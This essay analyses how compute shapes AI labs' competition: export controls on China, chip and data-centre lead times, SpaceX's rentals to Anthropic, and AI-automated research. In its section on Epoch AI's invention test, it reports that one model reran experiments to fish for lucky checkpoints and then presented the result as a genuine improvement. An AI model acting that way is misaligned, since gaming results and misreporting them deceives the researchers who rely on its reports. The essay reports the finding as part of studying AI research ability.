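Chinese labs cannot freely buy compute, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was about a million H100-equivalents, fewer than OpenAI alone was using, and China's share had been falling. Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American lab has at least 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. If both labs used compute equally efficiently, that gap would put DeepSeek about 17 months behind.

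Tang Jie of Z.ai said that the gap with American AI may be "actually widening", according to Epoch AI's essay. Chinese companies are buying more domestic chips, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Smugglers also brought in over 100,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, by one estimate. That is significant for an individual lab but small next to the millions that American companies own.

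Chinese labs have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries. A company called Speedmatrix operated chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3. Rented foreign chips don't count towards China's 5%, so ownership figures understate how much compute its labs can use.

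A rule issued by BIS, a US Commerce Department bureau, aims to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by using chips remotely (BIS, 2026). Since the rule took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

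The threshold is about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, according to KIberblick. At 30% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, half the compute used to train R1. They would need about 180 years to reach the compute informally estimated for Anthropic's Mythos. A Chinese lab could still do useful experiments on that many chips, but it couldn't train a frontier model.

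People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the usual gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Its next model, Kimi K4, might then not arrive until mid-2027. Annual releases would raise the average age of Moonshot's newest model from three months to six. This would add three months to the company's typical lag, even if every release came equally close to the frontier. The restrictions could also delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

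In July, scaling01 forecast that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Anthropic's Mythos Preview by the end of December 2026. The delays make that unlikely, although other Chinese labs could still do so by then.

The effects of the chip rule and the distillation safeguards are hard to separate because both became stricter at about the same time. The Z.ai delay began before the rule took effect, which points to the safeguards. American labs benefit commercially from restrictions on their competitors. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July and blamed distillation for China's rapid progress.

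Epoch AI thinks the capability gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years because Chinese chip production can't grow fast enough. It is less sure about the longer term, when China may make many more chips and American policy may change.

### Overtaking with a breakthrough

Copying and distillation could bring a poorer lab close enough to the leader to overtake it with a good idea of its own. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a lab five months behind has a little over a third of the leader's effective compute. A new method that made its training three times as efficient would put it slightly ahead. That is a large gain, about a year of progress if methods improve threefold a year, but it is much more plausible than a tenfold gain.

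The poorer lab would have its best chance with an idea that richer labs were slow to adopt, just as Google was slow to scale up language models. A leader might also hesitate to risk its largest training run on an unproven design. But even if a Chinese lab's head start attracted investors, the lab might be unable to buy the chips it needed.

Reasoning models are the closest recent example of such a breakthrough. They more than doubled the pace of progress on the Epoch index. OpenAI, one of the labs with the most compute, introduced them. DeepSeek followed four months later with R1 and published the model and a description of its training.

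DeepSeek then fell further behind. In January 2025, R1 was about three points behind o1 on the Epoch index, according to Epoch AI's record of the frontier. OpenAI released o3 in April, which scored 147, and an updated R1 scored 142 in May. By December, DeepSeek's V3.2 was almost eight points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. DeepSeek's largest known training runs had barely grown in that time. V3.2 took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, only 5% more than R1. The leaders could put far more compute into the new method once they knew it worked.

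## How quickly money becomes compute, and how long a lead lasts

American labs face no export controls at home, but they can't turn money into working chips immediately either. How long they wait depends mostly on whether somebody else has already built the capacity they need. In May 2026 Anthropic arranged to get more than 300 megawatts "within the month" by renting a finished data centre, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Other capacity it has ordered will not arrive until 2028–2031.

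### From a funding round to a working chip

A lab that has just raised money usually signs a contract with a cloud company, which then orders servers with AI chips. The chip designer, often Nvidia, needs processors made on silicon wafers, fast memory, and packaging that joins them into one unit. Meanwhile, the cloud company or a partner has to find a site, get power to it and put up a building.

Memory is one of the scarcest parts. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. HBM takes three to four times as much wafer as ordinary memory, and manufacturers are adding stacking lines slowly. The research firm TrendForce expects its price to rise from $1.67 to $3.70 per gigabit in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). At those prices, the 288 gigabytes in an Nvidia GB300 chip would go from about $3,850 to $8,500.

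A well-funded lab can afford that, but it may not find a seller. By August 2026, manufacturers had already allocated much of their 2027 output, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that memory prices had risen six- or sevenfold and that buyers might not get supply even at those prices (Sean, 2026, *Intel's CEO says memory costs 6-7x more; Micron keeps an 87% margin*). Micron's first new factory in Idaho will not start processing wafers until around mid-2027, according to the same article.

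Packaging and testing have similar delays. Nvidia has committed billions of dollars to six suppliers to reserve capacity for these steps and for parts such as substrates, the bases on which chips sit. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that the extra supply will arrive from 2027 through 2028. In *Cloud AI chipmakers race to secure capacity with long-term deals* (Liu, 2026), chip designers say that technical strength and low cost are no longer enough to win orders, because customers also want proof that a designer has secured enough manufacturing capacity.

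It is harder to generalise about how long sites take. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst distinguishes capacity that a lab has contracted from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online". The analyst names local opposition, grid connections and construction as causes of delay. A grid connection can take years where the network is crowded, though some builders avoid part of the wait by generating their own electricity.

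Once servers reach a powered building, they can be put to use fairly quickly. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks.

| Step | Recent lead time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory from existing factories | Makers had allocated much of 2027's output by August 2026 | Wafers and stacking lines |
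| Memory from a new factory | Micron's Idaho plant starts around mid-2027 | Building and equipping the factory |
| Packaging and testing | New capacity from Nvidia's 2026 deals arrives in 2027–2028 | Suppliers' production lines |
| Grid connection | Varies by place, sometimes years | Local network and permits |
| Construction | 122 days for the first Colossus cluster, in an existing building | Power and equipment |
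| Installation | About three months in early 2025, then weeks | Assembly and testing |
| Renting a finished site | Less than a month for Colossus 1 | An owner with chips to spare |

Many of these steps can run side by side, so the total wait is roughly

T = max(T_chips, T_site) + T_installation

If the chips take 12 months, the powered site takes 24 and installation takes one more after both are ready, the lab waits 25 months. Paying extra to get the chips sooner would save no time. The longer wait for sites is also a reason to secure them first. Under Anthropic Direct, its plan to lease chips in dedicated facilities, Anthropic is securing data-centre capacity early and putting off chip orders until it has a better idea of what it needs.

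A lab with plenty of cash could still lose computing capacity because its supplier can't borrow. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that some suppliers depend on outside financing and that, without it, capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". One agreement, worth $34.9 billion, ends if the cloud company Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies that depend entirely on AI data centres, though he competes with those companies and so isn't neutral.

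### Why a richer latecomer may find nothing to buy

Suppose suppliers can deliver one gigawatt of capacity next year and have already promised 800 megawatts of it. A lab that orders now can get at most 200 megawatts, however much it offers, unless another customer gives up its place. A higher price encourages suppliers to build more, but the new capacity comes a year or more later. Until then, when labs signed their contracts can matter more than how much money they have.

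In spring 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute because OpenAI was securing the best supply, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Google, which owns more AI compute than any other company, has also had to buy capacity from another company. In June 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Computing Capacity for AI* (2026) reports.

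Ordering early is financially risky, and it also gets a lab less computing for its money, because AI chips have historically delivered about 30% more computing per dollar each year. A lab that signs a long contract for particular chips may still be paying for them when its rivals have moved on to the next generation.

### SpaceXAI from builder to landlord

xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, by its own count. It moved into an existing factory building and used gas turbines for power, which avoided two of the slowest steps. The 122 days don't include the time that Nvidia and its suppliers took to make the chips.

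The campus had grown to 1.29 GW and 670,000 AI chips by September 2026, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Heffernan (2026) in *Musk and Colossus*. By October SpaceX had 1.4 GW and was aiming for 10 GW by the end of 2027, according to Heffernan (2026) in *SpaceX*. That would mean adding 8.6 GW in under 15 months, whereas OpenAI added 1.7 GW in the two years to the end of 2025. At $44 billion per gigawatt, which Epoch AI gives as a typical cost, the expansion would cost about $380 billion, five times what SpaceX raised in its record share sale. SpaceX has built quickly before, but this target looks very optimistic.

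SpaceX could build data centres faster than it could put them to good use. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. The site also had an ageing network and several generations of Nvidia chips. Mixing generations slows a large training run because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. In its prospectus, SpaceX described the rental as a way to make money from idle capacity, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). These accounts can both be true, since chips that a lab struggles to use will often sit idle.

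These faults matter less for inference, because a model can answer a customer's request on a small group of chips without constant contact with other buildings. Colossus 1 was therefore worth more to Anthropic, which had too few chips for its customers, than to a lab that wanted to train Grok on it. The software writer Martin Alderson suggests two further reasons for the deals in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026): SpaceX wanted revenue to show investors before its share sale, and it may be better than others at building data centres.

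Renting out computing capacity soon became a large business for SpaceX. In September 2026 its finance chief put the contracts at $41.1 billion a year, including a new one worth $1.11 billion a month, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026). This fits the known deals: Anthropic's original $1.25 billion a month, Google's $920 million, Reflection AI's $150 million and the new $1.11 billion add up to $3.43 billion a month, or $41.2 billion a year. SpaceX also discussed leasing capacity to Microsoft that summer, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

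By November, compute rentals brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that Musk told engineers they could be fired for wasting GPUs and warned that renting them out might earn more than developing new AI. He also sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine. A lab that owns its chips gives up rental income whenever it trains on them, so the higher the rental price, the better its own models have to be to justify using the chips.

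### Anthropic's search for compute in 2026

Anthropic had the opposite problem. Demand for its coding and office agents, Claude Code and Cowork, surprised the company, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Its annualized revenue more than doubled to $19 billion in the first two months of 2026, and its servers could not keep up. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* notes that Claude became less reliable as a result. Anthropic then counted use during busy hours (5am to 11am Pacific time) more heavily against subscribers' limits. OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits.

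Anthropic bought compute from almost any company with capacity. In April it expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave. The Amazon deal was meant to bring one gigawatt of Amazon's own chips online before the end of 2026. AMD later agreed to supply two gigawatts of chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* that in August Anthropic signed a $10 billion, six-year deal with Volta, a cloud company that had launched about a week earlier. Over 11 months, Anthropic's agreements came to at least 14.8 gigawatts, roughly ten times what OpenAI estimated it had at the end of 2025.

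Hardly any of these deals could help as quickly as the one with SpaceX. On the day Anthropic announced it, the company removed the peak-hour restriction for subscribers using Claude Code and raised limits for developers. The contract then grew several times:

| Date in 2026 | Capacity or price | Total value | Earliest notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 GPUs | Not given | Not given |
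| June | About 325,000 GPUs at two sites, $1.25 billion a month | About $45 billion | After three months |
| September | Not given | Up to $84.5 billion | Not given |
| October | About $3.1 billion a month from December | Up to $120.5 billion | January and March 2027 |

The September figure comes from 凤凰网. The others come from company announcements and filings compared in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The customer behind SpaceX's new $1.11 billion contract may have been Anthropic. That customer would pay $40 billion over three years, which, added to the original $45 billion, gives almost exactly the September total.

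Prices varied a lot between customers. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month per GPU, while Google's contract works out to about $8,400. The comparison is rough because Google's contract also covers other processors and may be for newer GPUs.

Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the initial periods. Musk called the original arrangement a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term, according to Quartz (2026). That gave SpaceX the option to take back its chips. In late May regulators asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements with its prospectus. SpaceX answered on 1 June that its business did not depend substantially on them, partly because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

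The short notice is therefore both convenient and risky for Anthropic. Bloomberg has identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that paid SpaceX about $5 billion in the third quarter, the same amount Anthropic spent on short-term compute. From December the SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly spending on all compute from July to September. If SpaceX gave notice as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the capacity under one agreement by early April 2027 and under the other by the end of May.

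Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but much of that capacity will come later. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of its $213.8 billion in conditional or cancellable commitments by September 2027. Its firmer contracts with Google, Amazon and others should deliver more before then. Google also wants more of SpaceX's capacity (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*), so Anthropic can't assume it will be the highest bidder next spring.

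The SpaceX deals show that a lab whose models sell can get more compute within weeks, even from a direct competitor. Anthropic didn't need to have planned for its success two years earlier, but it was lucky that a company with hundreds of thousands of working chips had no better use for them. SpaceX was already training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 when it signed, according to a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). If Grok 5 had many paying customers, or if other labs' models were selling as well as Anthropic's, there might be much less compute to rent.

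### Serving customers or training the next model

A lab can use many of the same chips to answer customers or to train models, so when compute is short, using more for one leaves less for the other. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's split between inference and R&D was roughly even in 2025, after R&D had taken a larger share the year before.

Suppose a lab splits its compute evenly between R&D and serving customers, then triples its total compute in a year. If customer demand also triples, R&D compute triples too. If demand grows fivefold, serving everyone takes 2.5 times the lab's original total, leaving half the original total for R&D, the same as a year earlier. If demand grows sixfold, nothing is left for R&D. A lab that also tripled its compute but started with 30% of it on customers could meet fivefold growth and still more than double its R&D compute. These figures assume that each request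 keeps needing the same amount of compute, but in practice labs keep finding ways to answer requests with less.

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its compute in early 2026, so it had to choose between research and serving customers. Less than a third of its compute bill in the first half of the year went to serving customers, which suggests that it mostly protected research and let customers run into limits. It also scheduled training around peak hours, according to Axios, so that the same chips could do both jobs, though this helps only as long as demand falls at night.

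A lab that limits customers' usage may lose them to a competitor, along with the payments that fund its next order of chips. A lab that instead takes chips away from research keeps that revenue but may have a weaker model to sell in six months. Renting compute from SpaceX at a high price let Anthropic put off this choice, which helps explain why it accepted terms that pushed it into an operating loss.

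The choice also affects how much a lead in total compute is worth. A lab with the most customers may need its extra gigawatts just to keep those customers, which would leave it with no advantage in research. Its revenue can still pay for more chips later, if suppliers have them available.

### How long a lead in capacity lasts

OpenAI's capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a construction delay can quickly erase a lead. Suppose one lab has 3 GW, another has 1 GW, and both plan to triple their capacity within a year. If the larger lab's new sites open a year late, the two will be level at 3 GW.

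More generally, a lab with n times its rival's capacity loses its lead if it stands still for

t = ln n / ln r years

where r is the factor by which the rival grows each year. By OpenAI's estimate, it had 1.36 times Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025. The table gives the delay that would wipe out this lead and two larger ones.

| Rival's growth per year | 1.36 times the rival | Twice the rival | Three times the rival |
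|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 months | 7.6 months | 12 months |
| 2.5× | 4 months | 9.1 months | 14 months |
| 1.5× | 9 months | 21 months | 33 months |

A late electrical transformer or a permit dispute could easily hold up a large site for three or four months. Labs of similar size may therefore swap places because of construction problems unrelated to their research or funding. A lab that uses many sites and suppliers has some protection, since they are unlikely to all be late at once. Morningstar's analyst thinks this gives Anthropic more room for error than smaller labs.

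Leads should last longer if growth slows. OpenAI forecasts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 GW by the end of that year would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year, already below the earlier pace. The 1.5× row shows what might happen later, if the largest labs came to use most of the world's AI compute and could grow little faster than chip production. At that rate, a lab would need almost three years to reach the present capacity of a lab three times its size. Early contracts would then be worth far more than they were in 2025.

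Measuring in chips instead of power gives a similar answer for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had 1.46 times as many H100-equivalents as Anthropic, but its total grew 4.5-fold in 2025, and at that rate a three-month delay would have erased its lead.

Extra gigawatts also take time to produce a better model. New chips must first run experiments and then a training run that may take months, so a lab that overtakes its rival in capacity may not release a better model until half a year later. By then the rival's delayed site may have opened.

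### The risk of ordering too much

Fast growth and long lead times push a lab to order compute early, and it must pay for that compute even if demand falls short. Suppose a lab earns $20 billion a year and needs 50 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue. If it expects revenue to triple next year, it orders $30 billion of compute. If revenue then grows by only 50%, to $30 billion, the compute bill takes all of it. If the lab had planned for 50% growth, it would have ordered $15 billion of compute. If demand then tripled, the lab could meet only half of it and would miss out on $30 billion of revenue.

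Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, and has signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term. For a while investors seemed to agree. Axios reported in April 2026 that demand for OpenAI's shares had weakened after it spent heavily on compute. Anthropic then ran short of compute, which shows the risk of such caution when sales take off.

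Cancellable contracts are a partial hedge. Anthropic could cut its costs by about $3.1 billion a month by June 2027 if it gave SpaceX notice at the first opportunity. It pays higher prices for this flexibility, and SpaceX can also cancel. Most of Anthropic's other commitments are harder to get out of.

Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026, but it rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, compared with a rise of $6.8 billion in the second quarter. The company expects its growth rate to decline. According to Kahn, customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue at the end of June, less than a sixth of what Anthropic has to pay for compute in the year from October 2026. The rest has to come from sales that are not yet under contract.

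If demand for AI slowed across the industry, the owners of data centres would suffer too. SpaceX gets more than half its revenue from compute customers, and the largest customer can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Rents would probably fall as labs gave up capacity. A lab that had ordered little could then rent chips for less than a lab that had ordered early and was still paying the old price.

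## Does AI that does AI research make compute more decisive?

A lab with more chips than its customers need can use the rest to run AI agents on its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. An hour of an agent's work may be worth far less than an hour of a researcher's, but OpenAI is clearly using compute to get a lot of research work done.

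Labs used to need people to think of the experiments they ran on their chips, so a poorer lab could hope to win with better people and ideas. With AI agents, a lab can use chips to think of experiments as well as run them. If the agents find more efficient methods, the lab can run more agents, or better ones, on the same hardware. The lab with the most compute could then also get ahead in ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" in this way.

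AI labour is already a large expense. In August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). This growth is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, compared with about $350,000 in pay for a junior research scientist. OpenAI presumably spends less than those prices to run its own models. Even so, a lab with a tenth of the budget would have to give its researchers far fewer agents or take chips away from their experiments.

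### Ten times the labour on the same chips

How much extra labour helps depends on whether it can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics:

F(K, L) = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour by people or AI, and γ is the weight on experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. If σ is below 1, they soon have more ideas than they can test.

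Suppose γ is 0.5 and K, L and F all start at 1. The lab then multiplies its labour by ten while K stays the same.

- With easy substitution (σ = 2), ρ is 0.5 and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3.
- With hard substitution (σ = 0.5), ρ is −1 and F = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8.

The difference grows as the lab adds more labour:

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
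|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity matters less when comparing two fully automated labs. Suppose two labs have equally good staffs of the same size, but one has ten times the compute. While people do all the research, the lab with more compute gets 4.3 times as much research effort if σ is 2 and 1.8 times as much if σ is 0.5. If AI does all the research and both labs divide their chips in the same way, that lab has ten times as much research labor and ten times as much compute for experiments. The formula then gives it ten times the research effort for any value of σ. Full automation therefore makes a compute lead more valuable, especially where experiments are hard to replace.

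The poorer lab could make up some of the difference with better agents. If its agents did ten times as much work per chip, it would match the richer lab's labour but could still run only a tenth as many experiments. Its research effort would rise from 10% of the richer lab's to 43% if σ is 2, but only to 18% if σ is 0.5.

### From research effort to a lead in ideas

A second equation connects research effort to progress:

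dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the lab's algorithms and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If φ is below 1, each further proportional improvement gets harder to find.

Suppose a leader has twice its rival's compute, AI does all the research at both labs, and φ and λ are both 1. If the rival's compute efficiency grows threefold a year, the leader's grows ninefold. With physical compute growing fourfold a year at both labs, the rival starts 3.3 months behind and is six months behind a year later. If λ is 0.5 instead, the rival is 4.7 months behind after a year. The rival could avoid most of the extra lag by copying the leader's methods quickly, so the leader would also have to keep its methods secret to hold the larger lead.

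Whitfill and Wu examine whether AI could improve itself faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which they call a software-only intelligence explosion. If σ is below 1, the number of experiments limits research effort, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1. They find that implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion only requires φ + λ to be above 1, which they consider possible. Such an explosion could turn a short head start into a very large lead.

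### Why estimates of the elasticity disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs responded by greatly increasing their compute per employee, that would suggest they can easily substitute compute for researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee.

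They then measured experiments differently. As a lab trains larger models, it may need larger experiments, so they divided research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. Each operation had become cheaper, but training runs had grown so much that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

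| Data or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu consider the results of these checks qualitatively similar to their main results. But calculating prices differently lowers the raw-compute estimate to just below 1, where unlimited labour no longer produces unlimited research effort.

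The near-frontier estimate has a more serious weakness. The researchers did not know how much compute each lab used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. They also calculated research compute from the same training figures they then used to explain it, which could account for much of the regression's almost perfect fit. They warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time. In Denain and Wu's breakdown, final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, which makes the assumed ratio look doubtful, though the two sources may define training differently.

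Both estimates also describe a period when people did nearly all the research. Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks, and cites Whitfill and Wu on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour, but leaves out limits on training and experiments.

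### What OpenAI's agents can do

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. These percentages are an imperfect measure of progress because researchers may give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

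Agents still often need human help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, researchers had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The work that only people can do limits the benefit of automating the rest. If agents did 80% of a project instantly, people would still have to do the other 20%, so the project could go at most five times as fast. At that stage, a lab with better researchers could still beat one with more agents. As the human share shrinks, compute should matter more. OpenAI similarly says that compute "may become more important over time as other bottlenecks diminish".

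OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have caused the increase, but OpenAI also had much more compute by then. Its researchers seem to have no shortage of uses for chips. When security rules restricted work on its Astra models that month, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. If they had enough chips for every worthwhile experiment, you would expect more chips to have stood idle.

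### Choosing experiments better than experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight new tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each attempt, the model proposed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them on a single H100. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of H100 time and 120 hours in total.

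The researchers also hired 24 experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. They compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. That is like reaching an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5, including the chip, and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

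This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models therefore reach a good result much faster than earlier ones, but their best results have improved less. A lab trying to advance the frontier needs better final results as well as faster ones.

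Some of the results suggest that AI labour can replace experiments. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, used its experimental compute more efficiently when it did more reasoning. In one version, the researchers made it keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It often wrote down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its compute efficiency rose 1.38-fold and the work cost 53% more, but the 95% range for the efficiency gain ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance.

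A model that can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from simply repeating the previous score and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

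The tests were easier than frontier research in some important ways, since every task fitted on one chip and had a quick, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54. However, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had never faced the harder version. The models were also worse than experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The best experts measured that variation in their first experiment and then ignored any smaller gain.

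Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 final submissions from models, and none contained a newly invented component. Most used standard recipes or combined published ideas. The experts didn't invent anything either, and 72% of their submissions combined known methods. TasteVal is therefore good evidence that AI can choose sensible experiments, but it doesn't show whether AI can produce the kind of new idea that would change the labs' ranking.

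### Trying to match a human invention

Epoch AI tested invention more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes asking two models to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

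Each model could use 3,000 GPU-hours, 75 times the limit in TasteVal. On a generous assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training considerably, and part of the improvement came from repeating nearly identical runs until one scored well by chance. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing useful. It wrote in its reasoning that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet its report presented the result as an improvement.

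More compute might not have helped much. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in their training data and still failed to match it. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 started to but gave up after several bad results. So the models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as having them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of agents that take projects from an idea to a written paper, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck.

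At $2 an hour, 3,000 GPU-hours cost about $6,000, which almost any AI company could afford. If models fail at this scale because they lack good ideas or judgement, a rich lab that runs 1,000 such agents might only get more misleading reports for people to check. However, the test covered just one invention, and Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked. The test did not measure how many human teams would have found something as good with the same budget.

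### How automation could lock in a lead

Anthropic has told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its share filing. Companies have legal reasons to describe their risks strongly to investors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full automation is still in the future, but that today's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to one another. Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute, so it doesn't seem to expect automation to replace chips.

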